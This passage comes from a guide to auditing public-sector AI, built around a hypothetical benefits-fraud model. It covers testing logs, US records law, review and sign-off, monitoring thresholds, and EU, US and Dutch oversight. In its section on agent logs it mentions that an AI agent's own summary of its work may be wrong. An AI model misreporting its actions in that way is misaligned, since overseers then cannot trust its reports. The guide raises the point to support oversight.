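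Deleting a row from a hash chain breaks the chain from that point on. Staff can avoid this by keeping the rows in an ordinary database and putting only their hashes in the chain, each calculated from the row and a random secret value. If an applicant withdraws from the pilot, staff delete her row and its secret value, then add an entry with the date and the reason. The chain stays intact, and a reader can see that one case is missing.

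The secret value matters because hashing alone is weak protection for personal data. A nine-digit benefit number has only a billion possible values, and a computer can try them all within minutes. The same attack works on any input fingerprint that the office calculates from a few predictable fields.

Bias tests create a harder conflict, because the office may need data on applicants' ethnic origin. The European Union requires the office to keep this data from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias. The office must also pseudonymise the data, strictly control access to it and record who had access.

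An outside auditor may therefore be unable to see the column she needs to recompute the error rates by group. The office could run her calculation on its own computers and give her only the counts, such as 400 wrong flags among 7,680 clean applications. She could add invented rows with a known answer to check that the calculation works, but she would still have to trust that staff ran it on the real data.

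The deletion rule also works only if an office knows when it has corrected a bias. In Amsterdam, the correction seemed to work on past data, but the bias reversed in the live pilot. If the benefits office deleted its data on ethnic origin after a similar success, it would have to collect them again to notice a reversal. It should at least keep the counts for each group, if the groups are large enough that the counts do not identify anyone.

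Most fields in a log don't reveal trade secrets, though vendors may object that they do. A version number identifies a model without showing how it works, and a hash of the model file does so more reliably. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the office can't calculate that hash, but it can send the same batch of applications at the start and end of the test and log both sets of scores.

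The threshold and the prompt are more sensitive, partly because applicants could use them to avoid being flagged. That is a good reason to omit them from a public version of the log, but not from the version that reviewers and regulators see.

### The volume of records from AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, writing messages and updating records. Even a single interaction with a simpler office assistant may involve user prompts, retrieved documents, outputs, system logs and metadata, among other things, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

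Suppose the benefits office used an agent to check supporting documents, and it took 50 steps for each of 40,000 applications a year. The log would have two million entries a year. Storing them would be cheap, but a reviewer who spent one minute on each would need about 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work.

The office could keep one summary row for each application and the complete steps for a random one in a hundred. This sample can be used to estimate how often common errors occur, but it is likely to miss rare ones. If the agent made a serious error in one application out of 10,000, there would be about four such errors a year, and the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of missing all four.

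The office should log every action that changes something outside the agent, such as a payment, a change to a record or a letter to an applicant, and keep a full record of the agent's steps whenever an incident occurs. These entries should come from the systems that carried out the actions. An agent's own summary of its work may be wrong, so the office should log it as an output, not as a record of what happened.

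### Which AI materials are US federal records

American agencies must also follow the Federal Records Act, which governs what they keep and when they may destroy it. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), a memo dated 21 August, explains how the law applies to prompts, outputs, audit trails and software. Whether such material is a federal record depends on circumstances such as whether the agency relied on it in a decision, circulated it, or brought it into its own systems. Using an AI platform does not in itself create a record.

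In one of the memo's examples, an agency keeps an audit trail of everything staff do on an AI platform. The trail becomes a federal record if the agency captures part of it and uses it to investigate an employee, but not simply because the agency retains it.

The benefits office's testing log would almost certainly be a record, because the office makes it and relies on it to decide whether to deploy the model. The National Archives also says that query results an agency never acts on are probably not records, and an official might apply this to the log because nobody acts on the model's flags in shadow mode. But the office uses those flags to evaluate the model, which is official business.

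Operating logs on a vendor's servers have less legal protection against deletion. The National Archives says that an agency has not necessarily "received" information just because a third-party platform retains it. If the benefits office never copied the model's scores into its own system, the vendor might delete them without either party breaking the records law. An applicant who later challenged an investigation would then have no score to examine.

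Agencies may destroy federal records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Existing general schedules cover records of AI testing, auditing and evaluation. An agency needs its own schedule for data it manages separately to train AI, which the general schedules do not cover.

An agency may also destroy an "intermediary" record, one it uses to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. Someone could argue that a testing log is intermediary to the test report and delete it the day the report is finished. Nobody could then recompute the report's figures. The memo lists testing records under a separate schedule, which suggests that the National Archives doesn't intend the intermediary rule to cover them. An agency can remove the doubt by naming testing logs in its file plan.

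Commercial AI software that an agency hasn't significantly modified is not a federal record. The benefits office could therefore keep its log for years after the vendor withdrew the model, with no way to rerun the test. A reader would then have only the log, which is a strong reason to record the full output for every case.

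## Independent review, sign-off and reassessment

Once the benefits office has an impact assessment and a testing log, someone who didn't build the system has to read them, and an official has to decide whether to deploy it. OMB prescribes little about this stage. M-25-21 requires that the official receive the reviewer's comments but doesn't require anyone to respond to them.

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* describes a fuller process, which an American office could copy:

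1. The reviewer checks the answers in the assessment against the evidence and confirms the impact level. If the assessment needs correcting, she goes no further until the department has dealt with it.
2. She examines the data, the model, fairness, privacy, security and readiness for real use.
3. She writes a report that separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones.
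4. The department commits to corrections or explains why it rejects a recommendation.
5. The senior official responsible for the program considers the report and the response.
6. The department publishes the report, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes live.

The guide suggests allowing one to three months. It also tells reviewers to assess the documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs", so a Canadian reviewer may never recount the wrong flags. The benefits office's reviewer should, because with a good log it takes her an afternoon. She should also ask whether the office set its pass marks before it saw the results, whom the tests left out, and who would be worse off than now. Her comments and the office's answers could look like this:

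| Reviewer's comment | Office's response |
|---|---|
| Major: the model wrongly flags 5.2 per cent of clean applications in group B and 2.9 per cent in group A. The office's limit is a gap of one percentage point | Accepted. No launch until a version meets the limit |
| Major: nobody has tested the model on live renewals | Accepted. The next shadow test will include them |
| Major: the assessment doesn't say how many people in each group caseworkers investigate needlessly now | Accepted. Figures added |
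| Minor: the office should publish the flagging threshold | Rejected. Applicants could use it to avoid a flag |

### How independent should the reviewer be?

| Reviewer | Access | Cost | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague who didn't develop the system (M-25-21) | Full log, and staff who talk freely | A few days of staff time | May share a manager with the people who want to launch |
| Chief AI Officer, oversight board or testing office (M-24-10) | Much the same | More staff time | Further from the project, but in the same agency |
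| Peer reviewer (Canada, Levels II to IV) | Documents; the model where possible | One to three months, and perhaps a fee | The public can read her findings, but the department chose her |
| Outside assessor on contract | Whatever the contract allows | Often high | May want the next contract |
| Journalist or academic with no contract | Often only public outputs | Nothing for the office | Greatest freedom, but usually after launch |

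The two American memos differ more in the reviewer's task than in the reviewer's position. In 2024, OMB told reviewers to ensure that the system worked as intended and that its expected benefits outweighed its risks. A reviewer who thought the benefits fell short could hardly approve the system. Under M-25-21, the reviewer only lists concerns, and the official may accept the risk anyway. The 2024 memo also required a yearly review by an authority not directly involved in developing or operating the system. M-25-21 excludes only people who took part in development, so the reviewer could be a manager in the benefits office who will rely on the flags every day.

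*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that each degree of independence is useful. Insiders know the system and can find problems early, but they may need permission to share what they find, and companies often fail to act on bad results from their own evaluations. Outsiders can publish freely, but without access they may misread a system or not notice that it has changed.

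Two audits of hiring software show why the audit contract matters. According to Bogen, HireVue required readers to accept a legal agreement before seeing its auditor's report, which didn't disclose how far the company had influenced the wording. The academics who audited its competitor pymetrics published their contract, protocol and budget. They took payment as a research grant before delivering any results, and the contract barred pymetrics from editing the findings except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticised them for an apparent conflict of interest.

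To prevent such conflicts from the start, Canada's guide requires reviewers to disclose any past involvement, relationship or payment, and warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems. But the department can publish a summary instead of the report if it gives a reason, and the guide only encourages it to publish its response. Readers may therefore learn that the reviewer found a major issue but not what the department did about it.

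Small agencies may struggle to find an independent reviewer even among their own staff. Langevin notes that some Chief AI Officers also have unrelated duties and little support. If the only two people who can read a testing log also built the system, the agency should borrow a reviewer from elsewhere. The benefits office can use a colleague for the recount and pay an outside expert to examine the group B problem. The expert would cost $30,000, a tenth of what the office expects to spend on the model each year.

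### Deploy, limit, fix or stop

Over a year, the model would find 200 more faulty applications than the caseworkers do and needlessly flag 200 fewer people. Suppose the caseworkers' 1,500 needless investigations occur at the same rate in both groups, with 1,200 in group A and 300 in group B. The model would lead to 900 needless investigations in group A, which is 300 fewer, and 400 in group B, which is 100 more.

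The office compares five options, using estimates from past data for the versions it hasn't tested.

| Option | Errors found | Needless investigations, group A | Needless investigations, group B | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the model and keep the present process | 500 | 1,200 | 300 | None |
| Deploy the model as tested | 700 | 900 | 400 | 2.3 points |
| Raise the threshold and investigate only 1,500 people | 590 | 630 | 280 | 1.6 points |
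| Drop address history from the model | 640 | 1,060 | 300 | 0.5 points |
| Use the model only for applicants with regular wages | 620 | 1,050 | 330 | 0.9 points |

A higher threshold would leave both groups better off than they are now, which is a serious argument for it, but the gap between them would still exceed the office's limit. The office could close the gap by setting a separate threshold for each group, but that would mean treating people differently because of their group. If the law protects that group, this may be unlawful discrimination, so the office would need legal advice first.

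Dropping address history could help if people in group B move more often and the model treats frequent moves as suspicious. The office would find an estimated 60 fewer errors than with the original model but 140 more than now. Amsterdam's correction also worked on past data, but the bias reversed in the live pilot, so the office needs a new shadow test before it can rely on these estimates.

Limiting the model to applicants with regular wages requires no retraining. But the office found this subgroup by searching its results, so part of the improvement may be luck. The office would have to confirm the result on new applications. Group B would also have 30 more needless investigations than it does now.

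Rejecting the system would also do harm, because caseworkers would go on missing 1,100 errors and needlessly investigating 1,500 people a year. Rejection is the right choice if no version meets the limit, or if the objection is to scoring applicants at all.

Deploying the model as tested would reduce the total number of needless investigations, but it would spare 300 people by burdening 100 others, mostly from a smaller group. The office decided whether that was fair when it set its limit, and an official who now ignores the limit would have to explain what has changed. M-25-21 sets no maximum gap, although OMB says agencies must stop using an AI system if proper risk mitigation isn't possible. Mitigation looks possible here, so the best decision is to drop address history, run a new shadow test that includes renewals, and let caseworkers choose the cases in the meantime.

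### Who signs, and for what

OMB wants officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept risk and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the outcome of the work. Such a person understands the work and can act quickly. But if the agency judges the head of investigations by the number of errors found, she has a reason to accept a model that burdens group B.

In Canada, riskier systems need higher-level approval. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text requires no special approval at Levels I and II, where the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program is responsible for compliance. Level III systems need approval from the deputy head, who runs the department, and Level IV systems need it from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Friedler and Selbst call this sign-off the only solid barrier to deployment in the Canadian system.

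Suppose the new shadow test confirms the estimates for the model without address history. A defensible risk acceptance could read:

> I approve this version only for choosing which applications to investigate. I expect it to find 640 errors and cause 1,360 needless investigations a year, compared with 500 and 1,500 without it. About 300 of the needless investigations will be in group B, as many as now, but group B's false positive rate will be half a percentage point higher than group A's. We rejected a version that found 60 more errors because it also burdened 100 more people in group B. I have read the reviewer's comments and our responses. I have no evidence that caseworkers reject wrong flags, so I do not count their approval as a safeguard. I will suspend the flags if the results reach a stop level in the monitoring plan. This approval expires in twelve months.

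This statement contains predictions that the office can check, names the people who bear the burden and gives the reason for rejecting the main alternative. It can't stay in force indefinitely just because nobody reviews it. A security authorisation for the computer system can't replace it, because OMB treats security authorisation as a separate process.

### Monitoring and alert levels

OMB's M-25-21 still requires ongoing monitoring, although Langevin describes it as a move from continuous monitoring to periodic reassessment. The monitoring is meant to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system, its context or its data, with testing and periodic human review "where feasible". The memo doesn't set levels at which an agency must act, so the office should choose them before launch.

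| Measure | Expected | Look for the cause | Suspend the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per month | 167 | More than 200 | More than 250 |
| Errors found in each 500 investigations (about three months) | 160 | Fewer than 140 | 125 or fewer |
| Needless investigations in group B over 12 months | 300 | 333 or more | 400 or more |
| Errors in a yearly random check of 500 unflagged applications | 13 | 20 or more | No level, because suspending the flags wouldn't find these errors |

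The level of 125 errors matches the caseworkers' own success rate. With 1,360 needless investigations in total, about 333 in group B would mean a gap of one percentage point, and 400 is the figure for the version that the official rejected. A model that still works as expected has about a 2 per cent chance of finding fewer than 140 errors in any quarter, so a false alarm would occur about once in ten years. If the model's success rate fell from 32 to 27 per cent, the alarm would have about a two-in-three chance of going off each quarter.

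An alarm can go off even when the model hasn't got worse. If the office redesigned its application form and people made fewer mistakes, investigators would find fewer errors among the flagged applications. The random check helps to distinguish the two explanations, because a better form should also make errors rarer in unflagged applications.

Appeals can correct the ground truth. If tribunals overturn 30 of the 640 findings of error, the model found 610 errors and caused 1,390 needless investigations. The office can't assume the other findings were right, because some people give up or never learn they can appeal. If people in group B appeal less often, a count of successful appeals will make the model look fairer than it is.

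Complaints are better for finding problems than for measuring them. People whom investigators clear have no decision to appeal, but they may complain about a late payment. If five people who complain are all paid weekly, the model may be treating weekly wages as monthly ones. The office can test this by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the pay period. OMB requires agencies to offer the public a way to give feedback, where appropriate, and to use that feedback in decisions about the AI. Applicants may not know about the model, so few complaints will mention it, and staff should check every complaint about an investigation against the log.

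Feedback loops can distort the results without triggering an alarm. Suppose two towns have the same number of applications and errors, but the model sends investigators to 1,200 applicants in the northern town and 800 in the southern one. If 30 per cent of the investigations in each town find an error, the records will show 360 errors in the north and 240 in the south. If the provider retrains the model on these records and treats uninvestigated applications as error-free, the model will learn that errors are 50 per cent more common in the north. The next version will send even more investigators there, while the share of investigations that find an error may stay at 30 per cent. To prevent this, the provider should include randomly checked applications in the training data and correct for how likely each application was to be investigated.

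Using the model can also change the baseline it is compared against. After two years of seeing flags, caseworkers may look for whatever triggers them, so their decisions no longer show how the office would perform without the model. The office can preserve a comparison by withholding the flags on a small random share of applications, preferably handled by a separate team.

### Evidence that human oversight works

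On 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cutbacks. He explained that "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Rojas was talking about IT tools and AI agents, not benefit decisions. He would let agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had a strong risk management framework. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favour of keeping humans in the loop.

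A benefits agency can't adopt Rojas's position without a waiver from its Chief AI Officer, because OMB requires human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases." Still, Rojas identifies a real problem, since an agency can officially keep a reviewer in place long after she no longer has time to review anything. Three kinds of evidence can help show whether she still protects applicants.

The **override rate** is the share of flags that caseworkers reject. A rate of 2 per cent could mean that they approve flags with little scrutiny, or that wrong flags look just like right ones on paper. A rate of 20 per cent is no better if they reject flags at random. To find out whether the rejected flags were wrong, the office has to investigate a random sample of them. Suppose caseworkers reject 400 of the 2,000 flags, and the sample suggests that 360 of these were wrong. The caseworkers would have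 stopped 26 per cent of the wrong flags and only 6 per cent of the right ones, which is useful protection.

If a caseworker needs 20 minutes to read an application properly, reviewing 2,000 flagged applications a year takes 667 hours, or about 40 per cent of a full-time job. If the operating log shows that most approvals took less than a minute, caseworkers can't have read those files. Longer times are much weaker evidence that they did, because a file can be open while nobody is reading it.

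The office can seed the caseload with invented applications whose flags a careful reader would recognise as wrong. If caseworkers reject 45 of 60 such flags, their true detection rate for these mistakes is probably between 63 and 84 per cent. Some invented applications should contain an obvious error but no flag, to test whether caseworkers still look for errors themselves. OMB defined automation bias in 2024 as a tendency to favour automated suggestions too much and to ignore, or not look for, contrary information. Seeding covers only mistakes that the testers thought of, and caseworkers may learn to recognise the invented cases.

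The 2024 memo told agencies to train staff to combat automation bias. M-25-21 still requires training and assessment, but that requirement no longer mentions the bias. In Canada, a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also requires training at those levels, but the directive doesn't require testing whether the person catches the system's mistakes.

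If the benefits office loses half its caseworkers, it could flag fewer applications so that the remaining caseworkers still have 20 minutes for each. Otherwise it should stop listing their review as a safeguard and ask the official to accept the risk again.

### Events that require a new assessment

M-25-21 requires reassessment after significant modifications and otherwise lets each agency set its own schedule. The benefits office can tie its schedule to the twelve-month approval and list the events that end the approval early.

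| Event | Example | What the office repeats |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or threshold | The provider retrains the model | Shadow test, including the comparison of groups |
| New population | The office takes over disability benefits | Shadow test on the new applications; harm entries |
| New purpose | A manager uses scores to refuse claims | The whole assessment, starting with the screening |
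| Incident | A delayed payment leads to an eviction | Search for the cause; test of the failed safeguard; risk acceptance |
| Weaker oversight | Caseworkers have two minutes per flag instead of 20 | Oversight tests; risk acceptance |

The Government of Canada also requires a new assessment after a significant modification to a system. The system's impact level changes only through a new assessment, so a department can't lower it just by adding safeguards after launch.

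Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change after launch that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A deployer that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties. A model that keeps learning after launch doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider defined in advance and documented.

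Suppose the benefits office keeps the same model and purpose but doubles its investigations to 4,000 a year. If the provider's documentation allows for different thresholds, this probably isn't a substantial modification, although many more people will face needless investigations. As the deployer, the office still has to update its fundamental rights impact assessment, because the Act requires an update when the information in the assessment is out of date.

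Small changes can also add up. A provider might release five updates, each moving only 1 per cent of applications across the flagging threshold, and describe every one as minor. Together they could change the outcome for up to 5 per cent, or 2,000 applications a year, which is as many as the office investigates. The office should therefore use the same batch of applications to compare each update with the version the official approved, not just with the previous update.

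## How regulators and auditors check the evidence

The benefits office can choose its own reviewer, but not the inspector or regulator who asks for the file two years later. That person may have more legal power than the reviewer but will know far less about the system, so they depend on the records the office made at the time.

### Who can check in the United States and Canada

Three American bodies can check a federal agency's records on its AI systems. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can ask for the agency's record of high-impact determinations and receives reports of waivers. The agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, has a legal right to see the agency's records and can also subpoena documents from a vendor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress and can go to court if an agency withholds records.

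Inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can't fine an agency, reverse a decision about an applicant or make a vendor repair a model. Inspectors general and GAO also can't order an agency to switch a model off. They make recommendations, and the agency decides how to respond. OMB has more leverage because agencies must follow its memoranda and it reviews their budget requests, but its memorandum M-25-21 relies on each agency to stop using its own non-compliant systems.

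GAO's *DHS Could Better Address Bias Risk and Enhance Privacy Protections* (2024) is a typical example. Auditors spent 22 months examining surveillance technology at three law enforcement agencies in the Department of Homeland Security. They sent each agency the same questionnaire, interviewed officials before and after, and checked the agencies' policies for each technology against six privacy protections. They also interviewed experts from nine outside organisations, including civil liberties groups and an association of police chiefs.

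GAO found that the department was developing procedures to assess AI for bias but had none for its other surveillance technology. The department's civil rights office had looked at some tools more closely than others because agencies didn't have to consult it. The department agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations, but ICE and the Secret Service then described actions that did not address them. GAO could point this out in its report but couldn't compel either agency to do more. The auditors examined policies and procedures on bias and privacy rather than error rates, so an agency with good policies and an inaccurate tool could have done well in the audit.

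In Canada, the Treasury Board sets the rules for departments and can respond to breaches with measures the Financial Administration Act allows. It has no scale of fines like the European one. The Auditor General can examine a department's systems and report to Parliament but, like GAO, can only recommend changes.

### What European regulators can demand

Article 21 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give national authorities the documents needed to check compliance, along with any automatic logs the provider controls, if the authority gives reasons for its request. Article 74 also gives market surveillance authorities full access to the training, validation and testing data. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have found the other evidence insufficient. This limit may not matter much for the benefits model, because the training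 data could show whether the provider had treated uninvestigated applications as error-free, which the code might not show.

Article 77 gives bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, access to an AI system's documentation. In July 2026 the European Union specified that these bodies must send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which obtains the material from the provider or deployer where necessary. The authority must do this "without undue delay", but the law sets no fixed deadline. An equality body can still approach a company directly if another law allows it. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a system has breached someone's rights, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

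Article 79 covers systems that may threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. If the authority finds that such a system breaks the Act, it can order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the operator does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the system. The benefits office receives about 2,300 applications in 15 working days, too few for a shadow test to reliably detect the gap between groups A and B. The office would probably have to suspend the flags before repairing the model.

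The EU's AI Office, rather than the national authority, supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The national authority would still supervise the benefits office's scoring model. If the letter summariser came from the developer of its underlying language model, the AI Office would supervise that developer, while the national authority would supervise the benefits office.

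Officials from the European Union's AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, although they need a judge's permission where national law requires it. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. When an investigation involves a public authority's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority must assist.

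Article 99 sets the maximum fines:

| Breach | Maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a prohibited kind of AI | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover |
| Breaking the main duties of providers or deployers | €15 million or 3 per cent |
| Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request | €7.5 million or 1 per cent |

The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized firms. Since July 2026, the lower figure has also applied to somewhat larger firms, known as small mid-caps, for the second and third kinds of breach.

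Each country decides how far it will fine public bodies, so the benefits office might face no fine. Article 99 also doesn't list the fundamental rights impact assessment among the duties that carry the €15 million fine, so national law has to set the penalty for a missing assessment. The AI Office, by contrast, can fine operators under its supervision for breaking any applicable part of the Act.

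Articles 74, 77 and 79 have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 21 and most duties for high-risk systems don't apply until 2 December 2027, so a regulator who reviewed the benefits office's file before then would have few duties to enforce.

### The order of an audit

GAO published an AI accountability framework in 2021, with questions and audit procedures under four headings: governance, data, performance and monitoring. The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom have a joint paper on auditing machine learning. They warn that public bodies often rely on consultants or ready-made products and may end up using models they don't understand. An auditor can use both documents to decide what to ask. A practical order for the work is:

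1. **Completeness.** List the documents that the rules require and note any that are missing. Compare the number of cases in the intake system, the log and the report.
2. **Dates.** Check that the office set its pass marks before it had results, and that the official signed the risk acceptance before the first live flag.
3. **Tracing.** Find the test behind each claim and the log behind each test. Then work backwards from the logs to find tests that the office left out of the assessment.
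4. **Recomputation.** Calculate the reported figures again from the log.
5. **Sampling.** Compare randomly chosen entries with the original documents. Check exclusions, late changes and scores near the threshold separately.
6. **A fresh test.** Send some of the logged inputs to the model again to see whether it gives the same scores, then try it on new cases.
7. **Interviews.** Talk to the people who prepared the data, the caseworkers and some of the people the system affected.
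8. **Findings and follow-up.** For each problem, state the rule, what happened, the cause, the effect and the evidence that would show the office had fixed it.

The early steps take little effort and help the auditor plan the later ones. If she begins with interviews, she'll hear the office's explanation before she knows what to ask about.

GAO made ten recommendations about face recognition in September 2023, and by August 2024 the agencies had carried out four. In one of the other six, GAO asked ICE to monitor whether staff complete their training, and it won't close that recommendation until ICE supplies evidence of the monitoring.

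### What early testing of an assurance method found

Outside assessors who use the framework by Kim and colleagues interview people and collect data, code, models and documents. They rate each stage of a system's life from "lagging" to "industry-leading", then give the whole system one of four grades. The lowest grade means the assessors didn't have enough access to evaluate the system. This is useful because an organisation that withholds its logs gets a bad grade instead of a note about limited access.

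The researchers interviewed four people about a tool that labelled business documents at a private firm and seven about the housing tool. They learned that the firm's managers had pushed for the project because they wanted to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. The developers hadn't consulted the intended users enough, and one interviewee described "building something that no one was asking for". The firm never deployed the tool. At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model affected people later on but had no way to find out.

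An auditor who only recalculated error rates would have missed these problems. The interviews also showed that it helps to start early, because three successive teams had worked on the housing model and one user struggled to remember the early work. Some of the less technical staff found the questions hard, and one doubted that people in need of housing would understand them. An auditor who speaks to benefit applicants should therefore ask how long they waited for their money and what the office told them, rather than whether the model's "problem formulation" was sound.

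But the researchers didn't collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, and they interviewed nobody who needed housing, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the checks on outcomes. By the framework's own standard, a strict assessor might have given both systems the lowest grade, for inadequate access. One of the six outside experts couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to such an assessment, which is a good argument for giving auditors a legal right of access.

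### Forty missing applicants

Suppose the benefits office had skipped its internal review and launched the original model after testing it on 10,000 applications. A year later, an auditor opens the file and sees that the office reported a difference of 0.3 percentage points between the false positive rates of groups A and B, within the limit of one point.

The auditor first compares the counts and finds that the report covers 9,960 applications, while the log has 10,000 rows. Staff had marked the other 40 as excluded for "data quality". All 40 came from people in group B, whom the model had flagged even though nothing was wrong in their applications.

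| | As reported | With the 40 restored |
|---|---|---|
| Clean applications wrongly flagged, group A | 225 of 7,680 (2.9%) | 225 of 7,680 (2.9%) |
| Clean applications wrongly flagged, group B | 60 of 1,880 (3.2%) | 100 of 1,920 (5.2%) |
| Gap between the groups | 0.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Clean applications wrongly flagged, both groups | 285 of 9,560 (3.0%) | 325 of 9,600 (3.4%) |

Excluding only 0.4 per cent of the applications barely changes the overall rate, but it hides most of the gap between the groups.

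The auditor then checks the dates and finds that staff made all 40 exclusions the day after they first compared the groups. The testing plan has no rule for excluding poor data. Staff tell her they excluded the applications because the address histories were incomplete. She checks the whole log and finds 300 more applications with the same problem, all of which staff had kept.

There could be a partly innocent explanation. If people in group B move more often, an incomplete address history might cause the model to flag them and also look like bad data to an analyst. The 300 other applications make this explanation harder to believe, but the auditor doesn't need to prove a motive. The test should include applications with incomplete histories because the office will keep receiving them and the model will keep scoring them.

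Next she draws 60 entries at random from the log, compares them with the original documents and finds no errors. By the rule of three, up to about 5 per cent of the entries, or 500 in the whole log, could still be wrong.

The sample also had only about a one in five chance of including any of the 40 excluded applications. If she had drawn it from the 9,960 applications in the report, the chance would have been zero. An auditor should therefore compare the totals first, then sample from the fullest list she can get, preferably the intake system's.

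She can check the corrected rate against the live results without putting anyone through another investigation. In the model's first year, investigators cleared 400 of the people it flagged in group B. About 7,680 people in that group had clean applications, so the model wrongly flagged 5.2 per cent of them, which matches the corrected test result. The reported rate was 3.2 per cent, with a confidence interval of about 2.4 to 4.0 per cent, so the live results alone should have made the office suspicious. She still reruns some of the logged applications through the model, because a change of version could have caused the same discrepancy.

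After interviewing the analyst and several caseworkers, she writes:

> The testing plan does not allow exclusions for data quality. After comparing the groups, staff excluded 40 wrongly flagged applications, all from group B. With them included, the gap is 2.3 percentage points, which exceeds the office's limit of one point. The official accepted the risk based on a gap of 0.3 points. The office should suspend the flags, correct the assessment and ask the official to decide again. I will close this finding when I can recompute a gap within the limit from a complete log of a new test.

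An American inspector general could only recommend that the office do this, but a European market surveillance authority could order corrective action under Article 79. The office might also have to pay a fine for misleading information if it had sent the authority the report on 9,960 applications in reply to a request, and if national law allows fines for public bodies.

### The Dutch review of nine algorithms

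The Netherlands Court of Audit introduced an audit framework in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). A year later, it applied the framework to nine algorithms the Dutch government was using and reported the results in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

The full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) by the Algemene Rekenkamer (Netherlands Court of Audit), sets out the criteria as more than fifty questions about governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, with ethical principles covered in all four. For example, auditors ask whether the organisation has set a purpose for the algorithm, checks for bias and keeps logs. The court chose systems that were in use, affected many people or businesses and seemed likely to have problems, so the failure rate it found can't be generalised to all Dutch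 government algorithms.

For each risk, the organisation had to explain its safeguards and supply documents. At least two auditors judged whether each safeguard was effective, partly effective or ineffective, and then rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. If a safeguard was ineffective, they rated the risk high unless the context or other measures reduced it. The organisations could respond before the court finalised its ratings. One high remaining risk on an important point was enough to fail the audit.

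| Algorithm | Result | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Medical fitness to drive | Met the requirements | None serious |
| Addresses for traffic fines | Met the requirements | None serious |
| Signals to municipalities for checks on welfare payments | Met the requirements | None serious |
| Covid support for businesses | Failed | IT controls |
| Housing benefit | Failed | IT controls |
| State pension applications | Failed | IT controls |
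| Quality of passport photographs | Failed | Agency couldn't check the supplier's model; no privacy assessment |
| Search for migrants' earlier registrations | Failed | No clear agreements with the supplier; weak evidence of IT controls |
| Police crime prediction | Failed | No check for bias; no privacy assessment; unnecessary data |

The three systems that passed were technically simple. The only two complex systems, used for passport photographs and crime prediction, failed. Simple systems failed too, mostly over access controls. Six of the nine organisations couldn't show that only the right staff had access to the data and the algorithm. Someone with improper access could change a decision rule or damage the data.

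The court's auditors used documents, interviews and what they observed during the interviews to judge whether an organisation had its risks under control. That is a reasonable way to compare nine very different systems. But a pass did not mean that the court had measured a system's error rate, so it would not by itself confirm the benefits office's figure of 5 per cent.

The court found a weakness that could hide missing applicants. Organisations didn't always compare the cases that went into an algorithm with those that came out. In large automated processes, they often assumed that everything had worked if there were no error messages, even though excluding 40 rows from a log might not trigger one.

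### What happened after the Dutch audit

The state secretary for digitisation promised to work on the shortcomings. She also asked departments to have their own information and privacy officers judge whether they could responsibly keep using the six systems, which had just failed an outside audit, in the meantime. The officers decided that the risks were sufficiently under control for the time being. Some organisations disputed the findings, and the court called the replies from the police and the migration department worrying.

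The police's one serious legal objection was that the court had applied the general data protection law rather than the law on police data. The government raised this in an answer to the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament, but conceded that nobody could predict whether applying the police data law would have led to a different result. An auditor can avoid this dispute by agreeing on the applicable law before the assessment starts. The police also had no check for bias, which the objection doesn't explain.

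Oversight expanded, but slowly. The Dutch data protection authority has acted as the country's algorithm regulator since January 2023, according to NL Digital Government. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the court later found the government hadn't properly assessed the dangers of about half its 433 AI systems.

The police kept their crime prediction system, CAS, for another three and a half years. Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* dates the start of its phase-out to 1 December 2025, after an evaluation. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’*, justice minister van Weel (2026) told parliament that CAS no longer met current standards and that fixing it would take more effort than it was worth. He said it had helped some police teams but that its exact operational value was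 unclear.

Van Weel credited a programme of quality checks the police had begun about a year and a half earlier, and didn't mention the 2022 audit. The audit may have helped bring about the programme, but his account doesn't establish that. He also said the police had received no reports of actual discrimination, only concerns from groups such as Amnesty International. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, because a resident who sees more patrols in her street can't tell that an algorithm suggested them.

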